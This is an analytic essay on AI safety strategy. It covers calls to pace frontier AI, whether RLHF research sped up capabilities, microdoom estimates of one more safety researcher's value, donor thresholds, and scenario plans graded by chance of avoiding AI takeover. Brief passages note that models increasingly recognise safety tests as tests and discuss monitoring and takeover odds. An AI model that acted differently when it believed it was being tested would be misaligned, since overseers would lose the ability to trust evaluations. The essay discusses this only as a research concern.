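Some people inside the companies have concluded that no company can slow down much on its own. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had 1,171, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wanted governments and companies to have the means to arrange a slowdown, but didn't ask for an immediate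 one.

Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published data on how its pretraining had improved over time, called on other companies to do the same, and proposed using the figures as a measure for pacing development. An agreement to slow down would need a measure like this to show who was keeping to it, but one company's proposal does not bind anyone.

It is also hard to know what the letter contributed. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favour of pacing after a series of security incidents, and those incidents might have persuaded them without any letter. Several signatories help set their companies' policies, so the letter may partly record a change of mind that had already happened. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Even that could matter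 if each company had privately wanted to slow down but assumed the others didn't. MIRI had proposed a similar "off switch" for AI development two and a half years earlier, when these signatures would have been hard to imagine, but nobody has shown that its campaign led to them.

The usual objection to slowing down in one country is that rivals will catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. Holding models back from release would give Chinese companies less to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. But the article distinguishes such delays from real pacing, because a company that holds a model back can keep building more capable ones. This also applies to GPT-6.1.

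Competition has already undone one earlier success. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. OpenAI had written a similar exception into its own rules in 2025. These exceptions make a promise to pause least useful when a competitor is close, which is the situation it was written for. Transformer's headline was premature, since OpenAI paused twice within the year, but Anthropic's pledge can no longer be counted as a lasting achievement of safety advocates.

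### Whether safety research sped up AI

Some critics think safety work has done harm. Michael Dickens, who writes about how to do the most good, believes that much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to commercialise. He would have preferred more theoretical work with no direct commercial use. He also worries, with less confidence, that research on aligning today's models crowds out work on the much more capable ones to come.

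The best test of his main claim is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Safety researchers developed the method because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In early 2022, OpenAI applied RLHF to a language model called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, came out that November.

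This fits Dickens's account well. People preferred the smaller model, which was less than a hundredth of the larger one's size and cost far less to run. ChatGPT's success drew enormous amounts of money and many competitors into the field.

Christiano defended the research in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF hadn't mattered much commercially up to then, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. The more valuable the method became, the more certain it was that somebody would have used it anyway. Holding it back might have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated what their models could do and then faced a more sudden jump in capabilities. He also thought researchers had to get the basic method working before they could study the harder problems that remain when people can't judge a model's output.

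His claim about imitation looks too strong. In the InstructGPT study, people preferred models trained with RLHF to models trained only to imitate human-written answers. His argument about replacement is better. AI companies had strong reasons to look for ways to make a language model do what customers asked, and were very unlikely to overlook this one for a decade. A reasonable guess is that the safety researchers brought a product like ChatGPT forward by between a few months and a couple of years. That was harmful if the world needed the time. But ChatGPT also did a lot to make politicians take the danger seriously, so an earlier release brought forward some of the response too.

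Not all safety work is like RLHF. Monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs and tests that block a release make AI more expensive and slower to sell. Methods that make models more obedient are more worrying, and automated alignment research may be one of them. By proposing training data, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 in 60 hours. The version Anthropic released closed 72%. Anthropic calculates that Sonnet's approach was roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its usual alignment training. If the result holds beyond the ten failures in the study, companies will be able to get new models ready for sale much faster.

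### Where extra work seems to have an effect

Researchers can substantially reduce particular kinds of misbehaviour, and the reductions carry over to situations not covered in training. These cases make it hard to argue that alignment work is futile at every level. They give much less support to optimism about avoiding catastrophe, because the methods have only passed tests that models increasingly recognise as tests.

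Of the ways to influence companies, testing before release has the clearest counterfactual effect. GPT-6.1 Astra was due out in October, and staff held it back because of specific test results. Monitoring has the next clearest effect, since OpenAI reacted much faster in September than in July. A public letter might eventually achieve more than either if it led to an international slowdown, which would affect every company at once. But the letter's effect is the hardest to separate from the other events of that summer.

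Even testing works only when a company is willing to act on doubt. According to 80,000 Hours, the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. But the company cancelled GPT-6.1 over faults its staff had identified. Tests that models can't recognise as tests would replace more of that doubt with findings, so they are promising work for one more researcher.

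## Estimating what one more person adds

Someone who could design such tests would still want to know how much one more tester changes the chance of catastrophe. Most attempts at an answer multiply the same few quantities:

gain = B × s × m × c − h

B is the baseline risk, s is the share of it that the whole field can remove, and m is one extra person's share of the field's effect. The factor c is the chance that nobody equally good would have filled the role, and h is the expected harm the person does.

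Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 20%, the field can remove a tenth of it, a newcomer supplies one two-thousandth of the field's effect, and there is a 30% chance that nobody as good would have come instead. The newcomer then lowers the risk by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.000003, before subtracting any harm. Some people call a one-in-a-million change in this risk a microdoom, so the newcomer averts three microdooms.

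The inputs aren't independent, which matters most for pessimists. Suppose research can remove 5% of whatever risk there is. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would expect it to fall to 9.5%, a gain of about 0.08 bits in the log odds of survival. Someone who puts it at 95% would expect it to fall to 90.25%, which nearly doubles the chance of survival and raises the log odds by just over one bit. Removing 5% of the risk is therefore a much stronger claim about research when the starting risk is high. People who expect failure mostly do so because they think the problem is hard, so they should probably assume that research can remove a smaller share of the risk.

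### Models of a growing field

In 2023, an EA Forum writer posted a set of models that tried to estimate, in microdooms, the value of one more career. The writer called the models extremely naive and assumed a risk from AI above 20%.

One of the models has diminishing returns, with each doubling of the workforce removing the same number of percentage points. It supposes that 100,000 workers would remove 20 points of risk compared with having none, and that 350 people were at work. This formula reproduces its result:

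R(N) = 0.2 × ln N / ln 100,000

R(N) is the reduction in risk that N workers achieve. One more worker reduces risk by roughly the slope of this curve, 0.2 / (N × ln 100,000). With N = 350, that is 0.2 / (350 × 11.51), or just under 50 microdooms (the post gives 49).

The slope is inversely proportional to N, so the estimate goes out of date as fast as the field grows. A count in September 2025 found the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other work. The model gives about 16 microdooms with 1,100 workers and about 9 with 2,000 workers, a figure one LessWrong writer had heard from several people by April 2026. The assumed ideal size matters much less, since raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the estimate for 1,100 workers only from about 16 to about 11.

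Nobody has a firm count of the people working on AI safety. The 2025 count covered organisations that work on AI safety, so it missed many academics. It listed ten people at one centre, but a researcher there put the true number at about 18. It listed 25 at another, where someone thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. People at companies are hard to count too. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people, about as many as the 2023 model started with.

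A bigger problem is that R(350) is about 0.10, which implies that the first 350 people had already removed ten percentage points of risk, half of what 100,000 could remove. No evidence supports that, and someone who thinks early alignment research achieved very little should reject the curve. If the most that 100,000 people could remove is 0.2 points instead of 20, the 16 microdooms become 0.16. The post's conclusion that one more professional averts at least one microdoom under every model depends on assuming that the field removes ten or twenty points.

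The linear model assumes that growing from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by ten percentage points and that each added person contributes equally, so each contributes 0.1 / 9,650, or about 10 microdooms. The two models give the same figure at roughly 1,700 workers, and beyond that the model with diminishing returns gives the lower one.

The third model assumes that a tenth of the workers produce nine-tenths of the effect. If 350 people have together reduced the risk by ten percentage points, the mean is 286 microdooms averted per person. But the median worker averts only 31, and even a worker at the 90th percentile averts 269, less than the mean.

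### Average and marginal effects

The figure of 286 is ten percentage points divided by 350 people, so it measures what the average worker has achieved, not what the next one would add. On the curve above, the average is ln N times the marginal effect, which is nearly six times with 350 workers and seven times with 1,100. Dividing the field's total by its headcount therefore overstates the effect of joining, and does so more as the field grows.

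Jordan Taylor's 2022 career estimate used this kind of average. It was the only earlier attempt Hazem could find when writing *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026). Taylor estimated that the research community had a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where alignment fails by default and safety work could plausibly matter, then divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have, and suggested assuming that each doubling of total research effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, perhaps 5–10%.

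Taylor accepted the point and added a correction based on how much less the field would achieve at half its size. In a simple version, each person contributes a fixed fraction of what the previous person did. If half the field would have achieved 70% as much as the whole, the newest member adds about 38% of the average contribution. The correction matters, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty about what the field can achieve.

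Another commenter doubted that any smooth curve describes how much each additional person adds. One brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving alignment alone but a reasonable chance with an organisation built around them. In that case the hundredth colleague could add more than the tenth. Returns would eventually diminish, but nobody knows whether they have started to.

A newcomer also has to estimate where in the distribution they will fall. Taylor argued that people who know nothing about their own ability should use the mean, since they are as likely to be exceptional as any other entrant. A third commenter replied that people usually know something about their ability, since someone with published research and a place on a leading doctoral programme has better prospects than someone with neither.

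How much this matters depends on how skewed the distribution is. The best evidence in these estimates comes from Norwegian universities, where about 20% of tenured staff produced half of all research output, which is much less skewed than a tenth producing nine-tenths. Impact is probably more unequal than publication counts, because only a few papers contain ideas that shape a field, but the level of inequality in the 2023 model is an assumption.

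### A deliberately sceptical calculator

Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between safety research and starting companies to make money for charity. Hazem built a calculator with deliberately modest inputs and published it in April 2026. It estimated that a new graduate in safety research would do as much good as someone giving about $5.1 million a year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives in poor countries.

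The calculation starts with a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe and assumes that each doubling of total research removes 5% of it. Hazem's career would begin in 2029 and last about 3.6 years, because the calculator ends it when AGI arrives. New researchers produce less than established ones, so those years count as about 1.7 years of average research, out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field. There is a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the place.

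Combining these inputs in the most natural way gives a reduction of about 0.019 microdooms. Hazem multiplies the reduction in risk by 90 billion lives. This figure is the 8 billion people now alive plus half of the 165 billion who might follow if each generation had a 2% chance of being the last. The 165 billion is halved because Hazem gives the catastrophe a 50% chance of being permanent. The result is about 1,700 lives, worth roughly $6.8 million at $4,000 a life. The published total is $13.6 million, exactly twice as much, so the spreadsheet must combine the inputs differently.

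Hazem then raises the total to $18.4 million, arguing that a donation to GiveWell's charities does only 74% of its usual good if AI may soon either end poverty or kill everyone. Spread over 3.6 years, that gives the $5.1 million a year. Counting only people alive today would cut it to about $450,000.

The 0.75% was an error. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, but in May a member of the team pointed out that their published estimate was 25%. The member also noted that Samotsvety had made no AGI forecast in January 2026, and that the real one was from January 2023. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources, couldn't say where the 0.75% came from, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

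The correction undermines the headline figure more than the method. The Samotsvety member thought the other default inputs looked reasonable, without having checked every source, and had independently reached an answer similar to the calculator's result with the correct forecasts. The 0.75% also falls between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the domain experts' 3%, so a sceptic could still choose it. With 25% and nothing else changed, the reduction rises to about 0.6 microdooms and the equivalent donation to about $170 million a year. But Samotsvety's 25% refers to a takeover by misaligned AI, which might leave survivors, so anyone using it would also need to reconsider the calculator's 50% chance of permanence.

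A separate estimate, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, varies widely with its author's assumptions. The low version assumes that a field of 10,000 researchers working for 20 years has a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%. The central version assumes that 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of reducing it by 5%. A year of work saves about one life in the low version and about 25,000 in the central one. Both versions divide by the number of researchers, so they give averages. They also treat the reductions as percentage points. If the author meant 5% of a 10% risk, the results should be a tenth as large.

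| Estimate | Main assumption | Microdooms averted per person |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, 350 workers | 100,000 people would remove 20 points | 49 |
| The same, 1,100 workers | As above | 16 |
| Linear growth | Going from 350 to 10,000 people would remove 10 points | 10 |
| Skewed distribution, 350 workers | The field has already removed 10 points | Mean 286, median 31 |
| LessWrong, low version | 10,000 people share a 1% chance of removing 1 point | 0.01 |
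| LessWrong, central version | 2,500 people share a 50% chance of removing 5 points | 10 |
| Hazem, inputs as stated | 0.75% risk, 5% of it removed per doubling | 0.02 |
| Hazem, with Samotsvety's estimate | 25% risk, 5% of it removed per doubling | 0.6 |

In the updated 2023 model, one more person reduces existential risk by more than 800 times as much as Hazem's stated inputs imply. Most of the gap comes from the effect of doubling total effort, which lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points in the 2023 model but by less than 0.04 with Hazem's inputs, a factor of about 31. Hazem's researcher also supplies a share of total effort one-eighth as large, and the allowance for replacement divides the result by another 3.3.

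### Whether someone else would take the place

That allowance is Hazem's own guess. Hazem supports it with figures from MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors. Applications are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers is growing only 1.25-fold. For newcomers, these figures seem to count against it, because the more people apply for each place, the more likely the runner-up is to be nearly as good.

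How much one more person adds probably varies a lot by job. Many research fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants, and together they will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Several still leave places empty because too few applicants meet their standard, and a person who fills one of those places doesn't displace anyone. Senior researchers who can supervise others are scarce, so a junior researcher who takes up a supervisor's time may add less to the field than the value of their own papers. A new supervisor adds some of the output of the people they supervise.

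The same is true outside research. Organisations often get hundreds of applications for general operations jobs and find almost nobody suitable. Without a good head of operations, an organisation may be unable to hire several researchers it could afford. Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety, and good proposals go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. One suitable person in a job like these could add more than their own output.

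A single probability of replacement is crude. If the job would stay empty 30% of the time and otherwise go to someone nine-tenths as productive as Ana, like Ben in the earlier example, hiring Ana adds 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 of her output. The estimate should also include what Ben does instead. If he takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, the field gains nearly a full researcher. If someone just as useful would have filled that job anyway, the field gains much less.

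### What a sum of money buys

Donors face a similar calculation, usually in basis points (0.01 percentage points, or 100 microdooms). In 2021, someone asked on the EA Forum how much people should be willing to spend to remove one basis point of existential risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) lists answers from about $100 million to more than $70 billion.

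Much of that range comes from people answering different questions. One respondent estimated what a basis point is worth by multiplying 7 billion lives by $5,000, roughly what it costs to save a life through global health charities, and taking 0.01% of the result, or $3.5 billion. Counting every later year too, with a 5% annual discount, multiplies this by 20, giving $70 billion. The answers between $100 million and $1 billion were guesses about which projects deserve funding from a limited budget, and their author later warned against basing large decisions on them.

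NunoSempere illustrates the difference between what something is worth and what it costs with headphones that he valued at $6,000 or more but could buy for under $500. A donor choosing among projects should look for the lowest price, however much the result is worth. The analysis's figures for money and staff are old, because he wrote it for SoGive, a charity evaluator, some years before publishing it in July 2026.

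His most demanding threshold assumes that donors spend everything they have on eliminating existential risk and only just succeed. He put the available money at $3–15 billion and the risk at 7–30%. At the middle of each range, donors would spend $9 billion to remove 1,850 basis points of risk, or about $4.9 million per basis point. Averaging over the full ranges gives $5.4 million. He would eagerly fund anything that removes a basis point for less than that.

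At the other extreme, he imagines a project that employs 10–100 million people for 5–50 years and reduces the risk of doom from 100% to zero. Employing about 32 million people at $63,000 a year for 16 years would cost some $32 trillion, or around $3 billion per basis point of risk removed. He would reject any project that costs more than this per basis point, because at that rate the problem couldn't be solved even with much of the world working on it. This is a rule of thumb, since a small donor might have good reasons to pay more than a government would.

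Between these he puts ordinary technical safety research, at $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. He assumes the field has removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of risk so far, with 300 to 10,000 people each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year. Even the upper limit of 2 points is a fifth of the reduction from the first 350 people in the 2023 models, although SoGive's editors thought the true reduction could be higher.

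The same simulation gives very different averages for this benchmark, depending on how they are calculated. The median cost is about $27 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion, because in a few simulated cases the field achieves almost nothing and each basis point becomes extremely expensive. A donor with a fixed budget should instead average the risk removed per dollar. That average is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or one basis point for every $7.4 million.

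The thresholds make it easier to compare the estimates for one person. At $150,000 a year, 3.6 years of research cost $540,000, leaving out computing and supervision. If the researcher averts 16 microdooms, reducing risk by a basis point costs about $3.4 million, which is low enough to fund eagerly. On Hazem's stated inputs it costs about $2.9 billion, barely below the level at which NunoSempere would refuse to fund it, and no direct evidence contradicts either estimate.

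The comparison with a salary also shows that Hazem's $5.1 million, which is an equivalent in donations to global health, is no reason to prefer doing safety research to funding it. Someone who could pay $150,000 a year to employ an equally good researcher who would not otherwise work in the field would do as much for safety as by taking the job. Whether a donor could find such a person is less clear, because organisations struggle to fill senior posts.

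Published conversions also need checking. NunoSempere reports that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, illustrated its model with a project that reduces existential risk by 0.6% for $8–20 billion. He converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point. If the 0.6% means percentage points, the reduction is 60 basis points and the cost is $133–333 million per basis point. His conversion would then make the project look about 80 times as cost-effective as it is.

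### When extra work does harm

So far h has been zero. In a comment on Hazem's post, Yudkowsky argued that this skips the only difficult part, which is "having the sign end up positive". He thinks the effects of almost anything a person does about AI will outweigh those of the rest of their life. In his view, even worthless research does harm by taking attention from better work, and exaggerated claims of progress do more harm by feeding false hope.

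He is probably right that few people's work has exactly no effect, but the size of the effect matters as well as whether it is good or bad. If 50 researchers each waste an hour on a useless paper, the field loses 50 hours, about a fortieth of a working year. A paper that helps companies build dangerous systems a month sooner, or leads a government to believe that those systems are safe, could do far more harm.

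People who write about these estimates suggest several ways serious harm could happen. Researchers have professional reasons to praise their field and their employers, which can make others feel safer than they are. They also have reasons to publish impressive findings that would be better kept quiet. Fixing small failures might remove the warnings that would have led people to prepare for large ones. Talking about powerful AI can also attract people who want to build it. NunoSempere notes that people from the rationality community, which took AI risk seriously early on, were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

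Suppose a researcher's work would avert 16 microdooms if it helps, and there is a 40% chance that it does equal harm instead. The expected effect is

0.6 × 16 − 0.4 × 16 = 3.2

which is a fifth of the original estimate. At a 45% chance of harm it would be a tenth, and at 50% nothing. If the harm were one and a half times as large as the benefit, the 40% chance would be enough to reduce the expected effect to zero.

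For someone in this position, finding out which projects are harmful may be worth more than becoming a better researcher. Reducing the chance of harm from 40% to 20% raises the expected effect from 3.2 to 9.6 microdooms, while doubling the researcher's output, with the chance of harm unchanged, raises it only to 6.4. Michael Dickens gave Hazem similar advice. He believes much past safety work did harm, and thinks people shouldn't start a career in AI safety until they can explain why it did and how they will avoid doing the same. He considers this more important than adjusting a model's inputs.

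Hazem proposed accounting for harm in the calculator by assuming that each doubling of the field has a 90% chance of reducing the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of increasing it by 10%. The expected reduction per doubling is then 8% instead of 10%, so harm removes a fifth of the effect. That is a small correction compared with Yudkowsky's view or Dickens's. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence for any particular probability.

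Rethink Priorities' 2023 model includes the chance that a project does harm. It uses random draws to set its uncertain inputs and to determine whether a project succeeds, fails or backfires. According to a commenter on Hazem's post, the defaults for a small AI alignment project are a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. The project therefore helps in about 2.5% of cases and does harm in about 1.1%. If the good and bad effects were equally large, the possibility of harm would reduce the expected benefit by about 43%.

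A 96.4% chance of no effect can be consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that ending up neutral is very hard. Research might make catastrophe slightly more or less likely even if, in nearly every case, the outcome would have been the same without it.

The model also shows how hard such effects are to estimate. When it counts a long future, even with 150,000 simulated cases, the expected value changes sign from one set of runs to the next, because a few cases with immense gains or losses dominate the average. The average stabilizes only after billions of cases, and even then it depends on the assumption that the inputs vary independently. Rethink Priorities says the expected value might be massively negative if, for example, projects were more likely to backfire in futures where people would have spread through space quickly.

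NunoSempere considers three responses for donors who worry about doing harm. They could fund only work that seems unlikely to backfire, such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. They could accept a lower expected value. Or they could decide that drawing attention to AI was once harmful but can't do much more harm now that everyone has noticed it. The last response addresses only the harm from attention, so donors would still have reason to worry about research that makes AI systems easier to sell.

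Replacement applies to harm too. If another researcher would have published the same dangerous result a month later, the first researcher is responsible for the difference that month makes. A person who uses this reasoning to excuse harm can't consistently claim full credit for benefits.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

Researchers have rough data on salaries, the size of the field and how unequally academics produce papers. For the baseline risk, they at least have surveys and forecasts.

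There is no comparable evidence for the effect of research on the risk. Hazem's 5% per doubling comes from the comment on Taylor's estimate that suggested 5–10%, and the commenter gave no data for that range. The ten and twenty points in the 2023 models are also assumptions. Experiments can show that a training method makes a model deceive people less often, but nobody knows how to convert that into percentage points of existential risk. The assumed chance of doing harm and the assumed shape of the returns have no empirical basis either.

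AI agents are doing more of the research, which adds another unknown. If their work counts towards the total, one person's share of the field's effect could shrink very quickly, unless human judgement still limits progress.

Replacement is easier to study. NunoSempere suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got into a fellowship with those who narrowly missed, since the two groups should be similar in ability. If most of those who missed found safety jobs within a year or two anyway, the fellowship made little difference to whether people joined the field, and a 30% allowance would be too generous for those who enter that way.

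## Choosing which scenarios to work on

How much alignment research lowers the chance of catastrophe depends both on how much progress it makes and on how good the odds already are. If alignment is nearly hopeless, a useful result barely improves the odds, and if it is nearly solved, people would probably succeed without that result. Nobody knows which situation we are in, so anyone working on the problem has to choose which situations to prepare for.

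### The success curve

People in this debate often picture the problem as a logistic success curve. This is an S-shaped line that plots the chance of success against progress, with progress in log odds. It is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If x is the log odds in bits, the odds are 2^x, and the chance of success is

p = 2^x / (1 + 2^x)

It follows that 1 − p = 1 / (1 + 2^x), and differentiating p gives the slope:

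dp/dx = p(1 − p) ln 2

The slope is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is about 17 percentage points per bit. It describes the effect of a very small step, while a whole bit raises the chance of success by exactly p(1 − p) / (1 + p).

| Starting chance of success | Slope, in percentage points per bit | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
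| 10% | 6.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 17.3 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 95% | 3.3 | 97.4% | 2.4 |

The curve only converts one measure into another. It doesn't show how many bits a year of research adds, and that number may be smaller when the odds are poor, since poor odds usually reflect a hard problem.

### Log odds as a goal

Yudkowsky thinks we are near the bottom of the success curve. In his April 2022 post he wrote that it is hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He proposed measuring dignity in log odds, because on that scale the curve is a straight line and doubling a tiny chance adds as much dignity as doubling even odds.

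Someone who is sure of the starting probability should choose the same option whether they compare options by probability or by log odds, because log odds rise whenever the probability rises.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the two measures can disagree when people average over uncertainty. The commenter compared a known 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that gives either a 0.1% or a 1% chance, with equal probability. The gamble is better, because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log odds are about −8.3, against −7.6 for the known 0.5%, so a person who maximised average log odds would choose the lower chance of survival.

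The commenter noticed that such a person might also avoid learning the truth. Suppose they think 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be the true chance of survival. Their overall estimate of 0.55% has log odds of about −7.5. Learning which figure was right would lower their log odds to −8.3 on average, without changing anyone's chance of survival, so they would turn down the information even if it were free.

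The disagreement becomes much larger when uncertainty is wider. Suppose a person thinks the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. One project would add one bit, doubling the odds of success, only if the 0.1% figure is right, and another would do so only if the 50% figure is right. Each raises the average log odds by half a bit, so the two look equally good by that measure. But the first raises the overall chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, and the second raises it by 8.3, over 160 times as much.

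Another commenter made the same point without numbers. They argued that someone who cares about expected value has reason to pick actions that would help if their model is wrong and we are nearer the middle of the curve, but that measuring success in log odds removes that reason. The commenter suspected that the measure was meant to justify alignment work to people who think it has almost no chance of succeeding, and didn't find that justification persuasive.

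The best defence of log odds in that discussion compares them to a gambler's bankroll. A gambler who expects to make many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling it, because 49% of the time they would have nothing left to bet. They do better by making gains that build on one another, and work on a nearly hopeless problem may be similar. Starting from a 0.1% chance of success, ten projects that add one bit each would raise it to about 51%. The first would add 0.1 percentage points and the tenth nearly 17, even though each would double the odds and their order could be an accident. A commenter concluded that people should aim to raise probability in the long run, but log odds in the short run, until the chance of success is no longer near zero.

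This defence has a problem, which came up in the same discussion. A person who expects all those later gains should already have a higher estimate. If nine of the ten bits are coming anyway, the chance of success is about 34%, and the remaining project adds nearly 17 percentage points. The same project adds only a tenth of a point if nobody is going to supply the other nine. In both cases, the change in probability correctly measures the project's value once the estimate accounts for what others will do.

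Log odds still seem a good unit for recording progress. As one reader of the post remarked, people measure their wealth in dollars without believing that every dollar matters equally. But log odds are a poor guide to choosing between scenarios, because they count every bit equally even though a bit is worth more in some scenarios than in others.

### What an unsure pessimist should do

A pessimist who isn't certain should often work on the less hopeless scenarios. Suppose a researcher could either improve the monitoring of AI agents, which helps if present methods nearly work, or look for a new theory of alignment, which helps if they don't. The researcher puts the chance of success at 50% in the first world and 0.1% in the second, grimmer one, and either project would add one bit in its own world, doubling the odds of success there. Even if the researcher is 99% sure of the grim world, monitoring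 raises the overall chance of success by 0.17 percentage points and the theory by 0.10. The theory is the better choice only if the researcher is more than about 99.4% sure of the grim world.

This calculation still gives the grim world 99% of the weight. That differs from acting as if the hopeful world were the real one, which Yudkowsky warns against.

The advice can fail for ordinary reasons, though. For the researcher who is 99% sure, monitoring is only 1.7 times as valuable as the theory. If enough people already work on monitoring that one more adds half as much, the theory is the better choice. Few projects are useful in only one world, either. Better security at AI companies, for example, would probably help in both.

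Uncertainty of this kind also makes effort worth less than a single estimate would suggest. The person who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 50% has an overall chance of about 25%. Starting from a single estimate of 25%, another bit would add 15 percentage points, but a bit in each of the two worlds adds only 8.4 on average. If the 25% instead meant a one-in-four chance that success is guaranteed and a three-in-four chance that it is impossible, extra work would add nothing.

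### Whether we are in the middle of the curve

In his 2023 essay on succeeding without dignity, Karnofsky argued in part that we are not stuck at the bottom of this curve. He estimated that luck and modest effort gave a chance above 10% of avoiding takeover. If he is right, each bit is at least 80 times as valuable as it would be at 0.1%.

Karnofsky thought that whether people believe only a miracle can save us also affects which work looks useful to them. Those who believe it concentrate on buying time for the miracle and supporting brilliant people who might produce it. Karnofsky believed we could be doomed even if safety work went as well as anyone could reasonably hope, and fine even if it went about as badly as possible. In the cases between those two, many kinds of ordinary work could make the difference, including security, standards and a good reputation with regulators. In *A Playbook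 for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he explains that this is why he prefers a playbook to a plan. Someone starting a company needs a plan because nothing will happen by default, but he doesn't think avoiding an AI catastrophe is like that.

His picture does imply that a bit is worth less than it appears. Suppose there is a 30% chance that we are doomed whatever anyone does, a 30% chance that we are safe whatever anyone does, and a 40% chance that the outcome is open, with even odds of survival. The overall chance of survival is 50%, but one more bit adds only 6.7 percentage points, instead of the 16.7 it would add if the outcome were certain to be open. That is still 67 times what a bit adds when the chance of survival is 0.1%.

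Pessimists can reply that anyone who has given years to the problem has a motive to believe we are in the middle of the curve, where the odds are about even and their own work counts most. Yudkowsky fought hardest when he thought survival had roughly a 50% chance, and he later gave up that estimate. He also thinks people should correct heavily for optimism. In his view, if a scheme in a complicated and untested field looks 40% likely to work, its real chance is zero, because surprises make such projects harder far more often than they make them easier.

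That correction is too strong as a general rule, since some untested schemes do work. It also applies to single schemes, whereas Karnofsky's estimate covers many routes to survival, including the possibility that alignment turns out to be easy. The suspicion about motives doesn't settle much either, because Karnofsky in turn suspects that waiting for a miracle suits people who would rather do research than deal with public relations. He adds that he would enjoy working from the pessimists' premises at least as much as from his own.

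Surveys of AI researchers suggest that we are near the top of the curve. For someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, another bit (a doubling of the odds of survival) adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of survival. That is a seventh of what it adds in the middle of the curve, but about 24 times what it adds for someone who puts survival at 0.1%.

### Scenarios graded by political will

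People who plan for advanced AI usually sort scenarios by what governments and companies are willing to do, because this determines how much time safety researchers will have. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research describes four trajectories, including a US national project to build superintelligence first, a light-touch approach by government, and the one MIRI prefers, an international "off switch" that could lead to a halt.

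*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends looking for paths to success that depend on the fewest conditions, and finds that MIRI's choice does well on this test. The idea is sensible because the probabilities of independent conditions multiply. A path that needs three such conditions, each with a 70% chance, has a 34% chance of working, and a path that needs six has a 12% chance. But the number of conditions matters less than how hard they are to meet, since a path with a single condition that has a 5% chance is worse than either.

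Greenblatt published a set of scenarios called Plans A, B, C and D in October 2025, graded by political will and by how much of a lead developers can spend on safety. He and five others also wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 that uses the same letters. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but doesn't predict it.

Hamamoto (2026) reports their estimates in *What Is AI 2040?*. The table's takeoff times and chances of avoiding takeover are medians from one author, Eli Lifland, who assumed that each plan starts in early 2029. The likelihoods are ranges across five of the six authors. The last column applies the formula for one more bit to Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover.

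| Plan | What governments and companies do | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover | Likelihood of the plan | Gain from one more bit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and make research transparent | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% | 11.7 |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% | 16.7 |
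| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% | 17.1 |
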